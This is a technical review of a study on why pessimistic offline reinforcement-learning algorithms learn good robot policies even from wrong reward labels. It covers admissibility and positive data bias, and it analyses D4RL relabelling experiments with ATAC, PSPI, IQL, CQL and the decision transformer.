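Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the data distribution, $r$ the true reward and $\tilde r$ the reward in the data. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ from the start of an episode when the rewards are $r$. The out-of-support cost is

$$c_\mu(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\mu(s,a)=0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Let $C(\pi)$ be the expected discounted sum of this cost. It is zero for a surviving policy and positive for any other. The constrained problem is then

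$$\max_\pi\; J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le 0.$$

The constraint comes from pessimism alone, whereas a designer would normally write such a constraint down and choose an algorithm that can handle it.

In the robot example, walking forever has a cost of 0. The data include the lunge but none of the steps after the fall, so at a discount of 0.9 an immediate lunge has a cost of $0.9\times10=9$. With only these two actions, walking forever is the only policy that meets the constraint, so the reward makes no difference. Once the data also include standing, any mixture of walking and standing meets the constraint, and the reward determines which of them is best.

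### Admissibility

The data can't show what reward the learner would receive outside the support. Li and colleagues therefore consider every reward $\bar r$ that equals $\tilde r$ on the data and takes any values between $-R$ and 1 elsewhere. All of these rewards produce the same dataset. An algorithm is $R$-admissible if, with high probability, its learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J_{\bar r}(\pi)-J_{\bar r}(\hat\pi)\le\mathcal E(\pi,\mu)$$

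for every such $\bar r$ and every rival policy $\pi$. The error $\mathcal E$ must shrink to zero as the dataset grows, but only if the data cover the rival. This means that the ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$ stays below some finite number, where $d^\pi$ is the share of time that $\pi$ spends at each state-action pair. A larger $R$ means more pessimism.

For the robot with negated rewards, one possible $\bar r$ gives +1 for every step after the fall, so lunging has a return of 9 and walking has a return of −10. A learner that walks does worse than one that lunges, but the definition allows this because the data don't cover what follows a lunge. If $R=2$, another possible $\bar r$ gives −2 for every step after the fall, so lunging has a return of −18. The data do cover walking, so a learner that lunged would score 8 less than a covered policy, however large the dataset was. A 2-admissible algorithm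 must therefore learn to walk. At $R=1$, which is below the threshold from the hand calculation, admissibility no longer rules out lunging.

Jin and colleagues' bound for PEVI is a guarantee of this kind for a single reward. Admissibility extends the guarantee to every $\bar r$ at once. This needs no extra data because the rewards differ only outside the support, and there the proofs use the limits on the reward instead of statistical estimates.

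### Why a pessimistic learner stays in the data

The proof chooses one particular $\bar r$. Let $\pi^\dagger$ be the best surviving policy under the wrong reward, and let $\lambda$ be a price high enough that no policy gains more than $\lambda$ in wrong reward for each unit of cost. Now consider the penalised reward

$$r^\dagger=\tilde r-(\lambda+1)\,c_\mu.$$

It equals $\tilde r$ on the data and never falls below $-(\lambda+2)$, so an algorithm with $R=\lambda+2$ must do well on it. Let $e$ be the error term for $\pi^\dagger$. Since $C(\pi^\dagger)=0$, admissibility gives

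$$J_{\tilde r}(\pi^\dagger)-J_{\tilde r}(\hat\pi)+(\lambda+1)\,C(\hat\pi)\le e.$$

The cost term can't be negative, so the learned policy falls at most $e$ short of $\pi^\dagger$ on the wrong reward. The choice of $\lambda$ also prevents the learned policy from beating $\pi^\dagger$ by more than $\lambda C(\hat\pi)$. Substituting this bound gives $C(\hat\pi)\le e$. The learner has therefore approximately solved the constrained problem without being given the constraint.

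In the robot example with negated rewards, an immediate lunge avoids a loss of 10 at a cost of 9, and a later lunge reduces both numbers by the same factor, so $\lambda=10/9$. This is the same threshold as in the hand calculation. The proof requires $R=10/9+2$, or about 3.1, because it allows for a safety margin and for wrong rewards as low as −1 outside the data.

The formal version also covers problems in which no single penalty works. It allows policies a small cost $\delta$ and defines the sensitivity $\kappa(\delta)$ as the most extra wrong reward a policy can gain by incurring that cost. If $\kappa$ never exceeds $K$, then $R=K/\delta+2$ is enough, and the learned policy's cost is at most $\delta+\kappa(\delta)$ plus an error that goes to zero as the dataset grows.

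For episodes of fixed length $H$, Li and colleagues state that a penalty of $2H+1$ for leaving the data always suffices. Their proof assumes that any policy which can leave the data does so at least once per episode on average. That is true when nothing in the environment is random, but it fails for rare accidents. Suppose an episode has two steps. Sprinting earns a wrong reward of +1 and leads to an unseen state one time in 100, while walking earns −1 and is safe. All later rewards are 0. Sprinting earns 2 more than walking and leaves the data only 0.01 times per episode on average, so the penalty must be at least 200, but $2H+1$ is only 5. The main theorem still holds, because a large enough finite penalty exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions, though the learner needs more pessimism to avoid rarer accidents.

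### Positive data bias and the main theorem

Staying in the data is useful only if the surviving policies that the wrong reward favours are also good under the true reward. Let $\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ be the policies that solve the constrained problem to within $\delta$: they fall at most $\delta$ short on the wrong reward and have a cost of at most $\delta$. The data are $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for a class of wrong rewards if, whichever of those rewards the learner receives, every policy $\pi$ in $\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ satisfies

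$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi)\le\epsilon+O(\delta)$$

at every $\delta\ge0$. Here $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy for the true reward, and $O(\delta)$ is at most a fixed multiple of $\delta$. When $\epsilon=0$ the bias is infinite.

The bias depends on the rewards as well as the data. When the robot can only walk or lunge, $\epsilon$ is 0 for every bounded reward. When it can also stand, $\epsilon$ is still 0 if the class contains only the true reward, but rises to 10 if the class includes its negation. It is also 10 for the zero reward, because walking and standing then tie and the definition counts the worst of the tied policies, although a particular algorithm might happen to walk.

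The main result, Theorem 2, assumes that the wrong rewards lie between −1 and 1, that a surviving policy exists and that $\kappa(\delta)$ goes to zero with $\delta$. The data must also cover the solution of the constrained problem. If the algorithm is $(K/\delta+2)$-admissible, its policy satisfies, with high probability,

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\le\epsilon+O(\iota)$$

and

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\big(\hat\pi\text{ has left the data by step }t\big)\le\iota,$$

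with $\iota=\delta+\kappa(\delta)+o(1)$.

The first inequality bounds the loss in true return. The term $\epsilon$ depends on the data and the wrong reward, so neither more pessimism nor more records of the same kind can reduce it. The terms $\delta$ and $\kappa(\delta)$ fall as pessimism increases, and $o(1)$ falls as the dataset grows. However, a smaller $\delta$ requires a larger $R$, which increases the statistical error. In the bound for ATAC, this error is proportional to $R/N^{1/3}$ for $N$ records. Halving $\delta$ roughly doubles $R$ when $R$ is large, so keeping the error constant takes about eight times as much data.

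The second inequality is the safety guarantee. If a run stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, the left-hand side is the probability that the policy has left the data by the time the run stops. This guarantee is weak for long episodes. At $\gamma=0.99$, this probability is only about 0.7% for a policy that leaves the data at step 500 in every run. For fixed-length episodes without discounting, Li and colleagues give a clearer version, in which $\iota$ bounds the probability of leaving the data at any point in the episode.

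### Which datasets have the bias

The definition gives no way to find positively biased data, so Li and colleagues also prove that several conditions are sufficient for positive bias. The table lists each condition in terms of the loss $\epsilon$.

| Condition | Wrong rewards covered | Loss $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| On the data, the wrong reward is within $\epsilon_1$ of a shaped version of the true one | only such rewards | $2\epsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$ |
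| An optimal policy collected the data | any between −1 and 1 | 0 |
| One deterministic policy, $g$ short of optimal, collected the data | any between −1 and 1 | $g$ |
| Every recorded action is within $\epsilon'$ of optimal | any between −1 and 1 | $\epsilon'/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Every full-length recording earns within $g$ of the optimal return | any between −1 and 1 | $g$ |

Potential-based shaping adds $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ to each reward, where $h$ is any function of the state. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for $-h(s_0)$ at the start, which no policy can change, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The condition allows any bounded error outside the data, but errors on the data add up. At $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 per step gives an $\epsilon$ of 2.

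**Expert data.** If an optimal policy collected the data, every recorded action is optimal, and a policy can survive only by taking such actions. This proves what Shin and colleagues had conjectured. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which trains policies with IQL to test learned reward models, similarly notes that offline algorithms largely ignore rewards on purely expert data and behave like imitation learning. It therefore reports a zero-reward score for each task as a reference.

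A slightly imperfect expert can remove the bias if its actions are random. Suppose the recorded robot walks 99% of the time and stands still 1% of the time. A behaviour clone earns 9.9 out of 10. With negated rewards and enough data, the pessimistic learner learns that standing is safe and stands forever, earning 0. This is why the condition for suboptimal policies requires them to be deterministic.

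**Length bias.** The condition that every recorded action is nearly optimal is stricter than necessary. The robot data violate it because they contain lunges, which are far from optimal. The grid-world data also violate it because they include the step into the lava, although Li and colleagues list the grid world as satisfying it.

A weaker condition from the same appendix does fit the robot. It ignores any action that raises the future out-of-support cost by at least $\alpha$ and requires only the remaining actions to be within $\beta$ of optimal. A policy with cost $\delta$ then loses at most

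$$\frac{\beta+\delta/\alpha}{1-\gamma}$$

in true return. A lunge raises the cost by 9 and walking is optimal, so $\alpha=9$ and $\beta=0$, and the bound is $10\delta/9$. A robot that walks for a while and then lunges loses exactly this much. The condition captures length bias well: bad actions may appear in the data as long as they soon lead out of them.

**Full-length recordings.** Li and colleagues' simpler test for fixed-length tasks requires every recording that lasts to the end to be nearly optimal. The grid-world data pass this test. However, the proof assumes that the data collection could have produced every run that stays in the data. This holds if a single policy collected all the data, but it can fail for a mixture of policies.

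Suppose episodes have three steps and two policies collected the data. Policy A earns 1 on the first step and 0 on each of the other two. Policy B earns 0 on the first step and reaches the same state as A, but then falls, which ends its recording. Every full-length recording therefore earns 1, the best possible return. With negated rewards, a pessimistic learner can take B's first step and A's last two, surviving to the end with a true return of 0. Combining parts of different recordings is usually an advantage of offline reinforcement learning, but with a wrong reward the learner can choose parts that together give a low true return.

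**Reaching a goal.** If the data record the goal as a state the agent never leaves, an agent that reaches it can stay within the data forever, whereas the data from failed attempts end. The wrong reward at the goal can be anything from −1 to 1, because a sufficiently pessimistic learner treats leaving the data as even worse. In a fixed-length task, a failed attempt can last as long as a successful one, which removes the bias toward the goal. Li and colleagues suggest adding an extra time step that only successful runs can reach, or cutting failed runs one step short, as the grid-world rule does.

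### Doubly robust and intrinsically safe

Li and colleagues draw two corollaries from the theorem. The first is that offline reinforcement learning is "doubly robust", meaning that it can learn a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias. They borrow the term from methods for estimating a policy's value, where it describes an estimate that remains accurate if either of two models is right. The theorem covers both cases because a correct reward is the simplest case of the shaping condition, with $h=0$ and $\epsilon_1=0$.

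Both halves also need data that cover an optimal policy. If the data don't cover one, $\epsilon$ has to include the resulting shortfall, even with the correct reward. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes the underlying drawback of pessimism: the learned policy avoids poorly covered regions even when their true value may be high. Li and colleagues likewise warn that the bias in a dataset can conflict with what the user wants, in which case the right reward would not produce the right behaviour.

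The second corollary is that offline reinforcement learning is "intrinsically safe". If the data contain only safe states and some safe policy stays within them, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability. This follows from the survival instinct alone, so it does not require positive bias and does not guarantee anything about the true return. The policies that collected the data can be unsafe, as long as the unsafe states are deleted afterwards and at least one policy can stay within the remaining states.

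Li and colleagues point out on their web page that methods built for safe offline learning solve a different problem. Those methods learn from both safe and unsafe data, with violations labeled. The corollary instead suits settings where collecting unsafe examples would be expensive or unethical. Li and colleagues tested it on a set of safety tasks with filtered data.

### The algorithms covered

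Li and colleagues give admissibility results for nine algorithms, all for problems with finitely many states and actions. The last column shows how fast the error in their bounds shrinks with the number of records $N$. They did not try to make these bounds tight, so the column is weak evidence about which algorithm is best in practice.

| Algorithm | Source of pessimism | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ATAC | lowest plausible values, relative to the recorded actions | $N^{-1/3}$ |
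| PSPI | lowest plausible values | $N^{-1/3}$ |
| ARMOR | worst plausible model of the environment, relative to a reference policy | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| CPPO | worst plausible model of the environment | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| VI-LCB | penalty for rarely recorded actions | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| PPI and PQI | exclusion of rarely recorded actions | $N^{-1/4}$ |
| MOReL | penalty state for unknown state-action pairs | $N^{-1/4}$ |
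| MOPO | penalty on the rewards in a learned model | proof omitted |

Some of the algorithms in the proofs differ from the published versions. MOReL and MOPO originally assume a known reward, so the versions in the proofs learn it from the data. VI-LCB needs a larger penalty to allow for negative rewards. For MOPO, Li and colleagues only outline a proof, which would require a penalty that the original work does not specify.

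The list leaves out CQL, IQL and the decision transformer, three of the five algorithms in their main experiments. They say that the list is incomplete and that IQL resembles PPI and PQI, because all three base their value estimates on recorded actions. But this resemblance doesn't prove that the theorem covers IQL, which has no explicit filter that excludes rare actions. When CQL, IQL or the decision transformer does well with wrong rewards, the theorem may suggest why, but it doesn't guarantee the result.

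### Gaps between the theorem and the experiments

The definition of positive data bias already includes the outcome it is meant to guarantee, that a learner which approximately solves the constrained problem has a high true return. The theorem therefore explains a particular success only if someone can show separately that the data have the bias. The sufficient conditions help with this, but checking most of them requires the true reward or the optimal values, which a user with wrong rewards doesn't have.

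The proof for ATAC also assumes that the data match the full long-run behaviour of some policy or mixture of policies. In such data, every recorded action leads to a state that is also in the data. Recordings that stop just before a fall, which create the length bias, violate this assumption. The proof therefore doesn't cover the most striking experiments, including the one in which ATAC scored 91.5 on hopper-medium with negated rewards. The proof for PSPI does not need this assumption.

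The amount of pessimism in the experiments also differs from what the theorem requires. With rewards scaled so that the lowest is −1, the lower limit on values in the code for ATAC and PSPI corresponds to $R=2$. The theorem requires $K/\delta+2$, which is more than 2 unless leaving the data can gain nothing, as with zero rewards. At $\gamma=0.99$, $K$ can be as high as 200, so a $\delta$ of 0.1 could require an $R$ of about 2,000. The robot example shows that a much smaller $R$ can be enough, so the experiments don't contradict the theorem, but they succeed in a range where it gives no guarantee.

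The definition of support counts any action with a positive probability, however small. Li and colleagues created many of their goal-reaching recordings by adding Gaussian noise to a scripted policy, which gives every available action some chance of appearing. Under this definition, the support includes every action in every state that the noisy policy can reach, so the constraint excludes very little. A finite dataset contains only a small part of that support, and a pessimistic algorithm treats the rest as unknown. Some of the robustness in experiments may therefore come from limited data. If so, collecting more data from the same noisy policy could weaken the robustness, as with the robot that stands still 1% of the time.

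Finally, the theory assumes that the algorithm solves its optimisation problem exactly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores how hard it may be to find a surviving policy. The proofs for finite problems also use tables that can hold any set of values. A neural network would have to represent good values on the data and a sharp drop just outside it, and may smooth out that drop.

### Later theory

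Extending these guarantees beyond finite tables is difficult even when the rewards are correct. *A Tutorial* (2025) reviews a result for values that are linear in a set of known features, with data that cover only one good policy. The result also requires the reward to be deterministic and linear in the same features, and a separate random label for each step would generally not meet this requirement. The tutorial also describes a natural combination of assumptions under which it is still unknown whether offline learning is possible.

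*Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses the usual way of filling in missing rewards, which is to predict them with a model fitted to the labelled ones. Its setting therefore requires some true labels, whereas Theorem 2 can apply when every label is wrong, if the data have the right bias.

Pessimism about the reward itself can fail completely. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) considers a learner that must pick a good response from a pool without knowing which of several reward functions is the true one. A pessimistic learner gives each response the lowest reward that any remaining candidate function assigns to it. In the paper's example, two responses both receive 0, so the learner has no basis for choosing between them. This result doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because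 the setting has no long sequence of actions and no data support to stay within. But the tie resembles the one between walking and standing under zero rewards, where pessimism also gives no reason to prefer the better option.

The theory also implies a trade-off in how varied the data should be. Broader data can include better policies, but they also leave more policies surviving, and a learner with a wrong reward may choose a bad one. Results from scheduling fit this. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports that a conservative learner can benefit from training on random schedules, because they show the consequences of many more choices than narrower data do. The rewards in that work add up exactly to the change in total completion time, the quantity the learner should minimise. When the experimenters used incomplete recordings or a reward that didn't match this objective, the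 advantage of random data shrank or reversed.

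## Relabelling experiments on simulated walking robots

The theorem does not establish how many ordinary datasets have a positive bias, or whether practical algorithms are pessimistic enough to exploit it. To test this, Li and colleagues trained ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and the decision transformer on each of the 15 D4RL datasets for the hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah, with the true rewards and with each of the three wrong ones. Every score is again an average over ten training runs. The table gives ATAC's normalised scores on ten of the datasets.

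| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Behaviour cloning | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| hopper-expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| walker2d-expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
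| halfcheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

ATAC scored higher with wrong rewards than with the true ones on hopper-random and hopper-medium, and about the same on expert data. Wrong rewards lowered its score by between 18 and 53 points on the two medium-replay datasets, though it still did far better than behaviour cloning there. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC with wrong rewards did much worse than behaviour cloning.

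### Data in which longer runs are better

Li and colleagues plotted the score of every recorded run against its length. Most hopper and walker2d datasets have a strong length bias, and on hopper-medium the score is almost proportional to the length. Runs in that dataset average 457 of a possible 1,000 steps, so a hopper that kept the same pace and never fell would get about twice the dataset's average score.

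The episode lengths show that this is roughly what happened. The last column below is calculated from the other two using D4RL's hopper scale, on which a return of about −20 scores 0 and a return of about 3,234 scores 100.

| Policy on hopper-medium | Score | Average steps | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| recorded behaviour | 44.3 | 457 | 3.1 |
| behaviour cloning | 53.3 | 541 | 3.2 |
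| ATAC, true rewards | 84.8 | 808 | 3.4 |
| ATAC, zero rewards | 94.0 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| ATAC, random rewards | 92.3 | 999 | 3.0 |
| ATAC, negated rewards | 91.5 | 998 | 3.0 |

With wrong rewards, the robot hops slightly more slowly than in the recordings but almost never falls, so it outscores the data only because it survives longer. With the true rewards, it hops faster and falls sooner. Deleting the falls doesn't explain this difference, because ATAC with true rewards and the same deletion lasted 840 steps at the same 3.4 points per step.

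The rules for ending episodes may explain why moving faster lowers the total reward. An episode stops if the hopper's body drops too low or tilts too far, or if any joint moves too fast. The true reward increases with speed, but on this dataset the extra speed seems to have lost more reward by ending episodes early than it added.

In the hopper-random dataset, the robot stays up for only 22 steps on average. When trained with ATAC on negated rewards, it stayed up for 959 steps and scored more than five times as high as when trained on the true rewards. But it probably didn't learn to hop. The robot earns one point per step for staying up, so standing still for 959 steps would give a normalised score of about 30.1, and it scored 30.5. With zero rewards it lasted 714 steps and scored 22.6, exactly what standing still for that long would give. With the true rewards it moved forward but fell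 after 79 steps. Negating the rewards penalises forward motion, which may have helped such an unsteady robot stay up.

When Li and colleagues kept the true rewards but deleted the recorded falls, ATAC scored 18.8 on hopper-random, about the same as with zero or random rewards. Most of the improvement over 5.6, the score with true rewards on the original data, therefore doesn't require wrong rewards. Only the negated rewards did clearly better than the true rewards on the same edited data.

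Surviving longer adds less to the score on walker2d-medium, where the recorded robot already lasts 840 steps. A robot that walked at the recorded pace and never fell would score about 74, and ATAC with wrong rewards scored between 72.7 and 76.8. With the true rewards, ATAC scored 86.8 because the robot walked faster.

The Walker2d-random results show that a surviving policy can be hard to find, a difficulty the theory leaves out. With the three wrong rewards, ATAC's robot lasted only 150 to 231 steps and always scored below 6, compared with 6.4 for the true rewards.

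### Expert data, and mixtures with slower gaits

On expert data, ATAC's scores with wrong rewards are all within about three points of its scores with the true ones. PSPI's scores are almost as stable, although they drop by about seven points with random rewards on both walker2d-expert and halfcheetah-expert. The theory predicts this stability, but behaviour cloning scores about as well on the same data, so these results can't show whether the stability comes from the survival instinct or from imitation.

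The medium-expert datasets are more informative because both the medium and the expert recordings contain gaits that keep the robot walking. Survival alone isn't enough to choose between those gaits, so the choice has to depend on the reward. The table shows ATAC's results with negated rewards.

| Robot | Medium data alone | Medium and expert data | Expert data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper | 91.5 | 90.4 | 110.9 |
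| walker2d | 72.7 | 72.7 | 107.8 |
| halfcheetah | 41.4 | 41.0 | 93.1 |

Adding the expert recordings to the medium ones changed the score by about one point at most. The expert gait is faster, so the negated reward penalises it more, and ATAC apparently learned the slower gait. PSPI showed nearly the same pattern, scoring 77.5 on walker2d-medium and 75.5 on walker2d-medium-expert. The constrained problem from the theory predicts this result.

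The harm from negated rewards depends on how low the slower gait scores. For the hopper, the slower gait still scores about 90 points, so negated rewards look almost harmless. For halfcheetah, it scores about 41, less than half the score from training on the true rewards.

Zero and random rewards don't systematically favour either gait, and the algorithms' scores vary widely under them. On halfcheetah-medium-expert with zero rewards, ATAC scored 46.4, PSPI 52.6 and IQL 56.5, all below the 67.9 of behaviour cloning. CQL scored 81.2, more than it did with the true rewards. When surviving policies tie on the wrong reward, the result seems to depend on details of the algorithm that have little to do with the task.

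### Episodes of fixed length

Halfcheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so the data have no length bias. On the medium dataset, ATAC scored 51.2 with the true rewards and within about a point of behaviour cloning with the wrong ones. PSPI and CQL also scored about the same as cloning with every wrong reward. Li and colleagues describe this as an imitation-like effect of the survival instinct, in which the policy stays close to the recorded behaviour but the wrong rewards give no useful signal for improving on it.

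A score that doesn't change with the reward labels can also mean that the algorithm isn't learning from any of them. On halfcheetah-random, ATAC scored 2.2 with the true rewards and with each set of wrong rewards. The true rewards were useful, since CQL reached 30.7 with them and IQL 18.6, but ATAC didn't benefit from them. Wrong-reward scores should therefore be compared with true-reward scores, preferably from more than one algorithm.

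### Diverse data

The medium-replay datasets include many different ways to stay up, some of them useless, and their length bias is weaker.

With the true rewards, ATAC scored 101.5 on the hopper medium-replay dataset and 84.8 on the less diverse medium dataset. With negated rewards, it scored 48.1 on medium-replay and 91.5 on medium. The datasets also differ in average quality, so diversity may not be the only cause of the reversal. Li and colleagues conclude that diverse data can hurt when a good reward is not available, contrary to the common advice to collect data as varied as possible.

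The survival instinct worked well on these data. The hopper in the recorded data lasts 197 steps on average, while ATAC's policies lasted more than 900 under every wrong reward. PSPI's policies lasted 996 or more, but they scored only 32.4 with zero rewards and 31.0 with negated rewards. A hopper that stood still for a full episode would score about 31.3, so these policies probably kept the hopper standing still, like the standing action in the robot example.

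Both algorithms still outperformed the recorded behaviour with every wrong reward. ATAC's lowest score on hopper-medium-replay was 48.1, more than three times the score of the recorded behaviour and well above behaviour cloning's 26.7. A policy trained on a wrong reward can therefore be much worse than one trained on the true reward and still be better than the policy that collected the data.

### What happens when the falls are deleted

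In the hopper and walker2d experiments with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues replaced the rewards and also deleted the transitions in which the robot fell. They deleted the whole transition instead of just the flag that ends the episode, because D4RL stores a placeholder instead of the real next state at those steps.

To separate the effects of the two changes, they also trained the algorithms with true rewards on the data without the falls. They left the decision transformer out of this test because it doesn't use terminal signals.

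| Dataset | Algorithm | True, falls kept | True, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| hopper-medium-replay | PSPI | 101.4 | 99.1 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 31.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | CQL | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| walker2d-medium | CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
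| hopper-expert | IQL | 110.3 | 24.3 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 48.5 |
| hopper-expert | CQL | 101.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 66.0 |

Removing the falls from hopper-medium-replay lowers ATAC's and PSPI's scores by only about two points, so their much lower scores with wrong rewards there come from the rewards. IQL and CQL fail on this dataset even when every reward is correct. On walker2d-medium, CQL does no better with the true rewards than with wrong ones once the falls are removed, so its collapse there doesn't show extreme sensitivity to wrong rewards. On the edited hopper-expert data, IQL scored higher with each wrong reward than with the true one.

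Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes less stable without terminal signals. The training target depends on the network's own estimates except at terminal transitions, so errors can compound without them. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because IQL and CQL score between 92 and 111 with true rewards on the expert data for halfcheetah and walker2d. Halfcheetah has no terminal transitions, and walker2d-expert can have very few, since its recorded runs last 999 steps on average.

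Another possible cause is that the edited recordings stop just before a fall, so their last state has no recorded action. CQL penalizes unrecorded actions only in states that have a recorded action, so its penalty doesn't directly affect this last state, and IQL never fits a value to it. The network extrapolates the value from similar states, many of which come from normal walking. If that value is too high, the algorithm underestimates the harm of starting to fall, even with correct rewards.

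If this is right, the failures of IQL and CQL show that these algorithms have a weak survival instinct, but are little evidence about the effect of wrong rewards. Both algorithms are cautious about unfamiliar actions, but learning to stay upright from these data also requires caution about unfamiliar states. The episode lengths fit this account. On hopper-medium-replay, with true rewards and the falls deleted from the data, IQL lasted 101 steps and CQL 116, while ATAC and PSPI lasted the full 1,000.

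### Other differences between the algorithms

CQL's network was smaller than the one used for ATAC and PSPI, which could also have put it at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues checked this by training CQL with the same architecture as the other two. On walker2d-medium it still scored between −0.2 and 13.3 with wrong rewards, so the smaller network was not the cause of its low scores.

With the falls deleted from the data, CQL and IQL can still keep the hopper upright for a long time using negated rewards. On hopper-medium, CQL scored 89.0 and lasted 962 steps with negated rewards, compared with 46.3 and 504 steps with true rewards. On hopper-medium-expert, IQL scored 94.5 with negated rewards and 77.9 with true ones. Negated rewards penalise speed, which may have produced a steadier gait, as on hopper-random.

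With zero rewards, IQL should reduce to behaviour cloning for the same reason as AWR. As predicted, it often scored about the same as cloning, with 53.1 against 53.3 on hopper-medium and 36.1 against 35.9 on halfcheetah-medium-replay. With negated rewards, which favour the worst recorded actions, IQL scored only 18.1 on halfcheetah-medium-replay, about half of cloning's score, while ATAC scored 40.3.

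The decision transformer's scores often hardly change with the reward labels. Its four scores on hopper-medium lie between 62.4 and 63.5, and on halfcheetah-medium all four are 43.0. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the decision transformer doesn't explicitly maximise returns.

The decision transformer's behaviour with negated rewards supports this. The target return then comes from the runs with the lowest true returns, which on hopper-medium are mostly the runs that fell early. A model that followed this target closely would also fall early, but the decision transformer lasted 633 steps, compared with 630 under the true rewards. Its robustness on this dataset is therefore not evidence of pessimism.

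The decision transformer also complicates the comparison with behaviour cloning. With zero rewards, every target return is zero, so the model can only imitate, though it sees the last 20 steps instead of just the current state. It still scored 60.7 on hopper-medium-replay, compared with 26.7 for ordinary cloning and 65.7 for ATAC with zero rewards. A better imitator may therefore be able to achieve much of ATAC's lead over cloning on that dataset. The lead on hopper-medium is harder to explain this way, because the decision transformer scored 63.5 with zero rewards and ATAC scored 94.0.

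### Tuning with the true score

Li and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the level of pessimism for each combination of dataset and reward label. They trained only two trial policies at each of four levels, chose the level with the best true score, and then trained ten new policies at that level for the published results.

A choice among four settings carries at most two bits of information about the task, far too little to teach a robot to hop. But if the settings produce very different policies, the choice determines which policy appears in the results, and someone with only wrong rewards could not make that choice.

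The selected settings suggest that the degree of pessimism mattered. ATAC did best at $\beta=0.1$, the most pessimistic value tested, on 11 of the 15 datasets with negated rewards, but on only four with the true rewards. This fits the robot example, in which negated rewards needed more pessimism than zero or random ones. A value of $\beta$ tuned for ordinary use may therefore be too large to protect against negated rewards.

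Results from Shin and colleagues give a rough idea of what can happen without this tuning. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, their CQL returns with true and zero rewards convert to normalised scores of about 47 and −2. Li and colleagues obtained 48.2 and 34.2 with the same algorithm, having selected a pessimism coefficient of $\alpha=0.1$ for the true rewards and $\alpha=100$ for the zero rewards. Other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap, but the deletion of terminal transitions cannot, because halfcheetah has none.

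Selecting from two trial policies is also noisy. With random rewards on hopper-medium-expert, PSPI averaged 101.1 during tuning but 58.8 in the ten new runs, and the average episode length fell from 925 steps to 546. Li and colleagues mention the small number of tuning runs as a possible cause.

Despite these problems, the results show that ATAC and PSPI *can* learn good policies from wrong rewards on several datasets, and the separate test runs make it unlikely that the best scores are due to luck. The results are weaker evidence of how often this would happen with a setting chosen in advance.

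### Replications and untested cases

Parts of these results have independent support. The earlier experiments by Shin and colleagues did not include random or negated rewards, ATAC or PSPI. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper, reports the hopper results, but it is an earlier version of the same work, not a replication.

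In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) used the same three wrong rewards to screen new datasets for testing methods that learn rewards from human preferences. They argued that D4RL was unsuitable for these tests because a policy can do well there even with a completely wrong reward, so they built the new datasets from other simulated tasks. They did not repeat the D4RL experiments.

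For most tasks in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, policies trained on learned rewards score between IQL's zero-reward and true-reward results. The reward therefore helped in those tasks, as it did for IQL on many D4RL datasets. None of these independent studies repeats the most surprising result, in which ATAC or PSPI learns to hop from negated rewards on the D4RL data.

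Li and colleagues note that they did not test model-based algorithms or image data. Their theory covers several model-based algorithms, including MOReL, and predicts that these should also learn good policies from wrong rewards if the data have a positive bias and the penalty for unknown states is large enough. Image data may be harder, because a policy would first have to learn which differences between images indicate an unfamiliar and dangerous state. The D4RL robots receive a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, so the start of a fall shows up directly in the input.

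## Relabelling and filtering experiments on goal-reaching and safety tasks

A walking robot gets more reward the longer it stays upright, but a robot arm that has to close a drawer should finish quickly. A learner that favours long runs might therefore do badly at such a task. Li and colleagues tested this on 15 tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm such as opening a door or inserting a peg.

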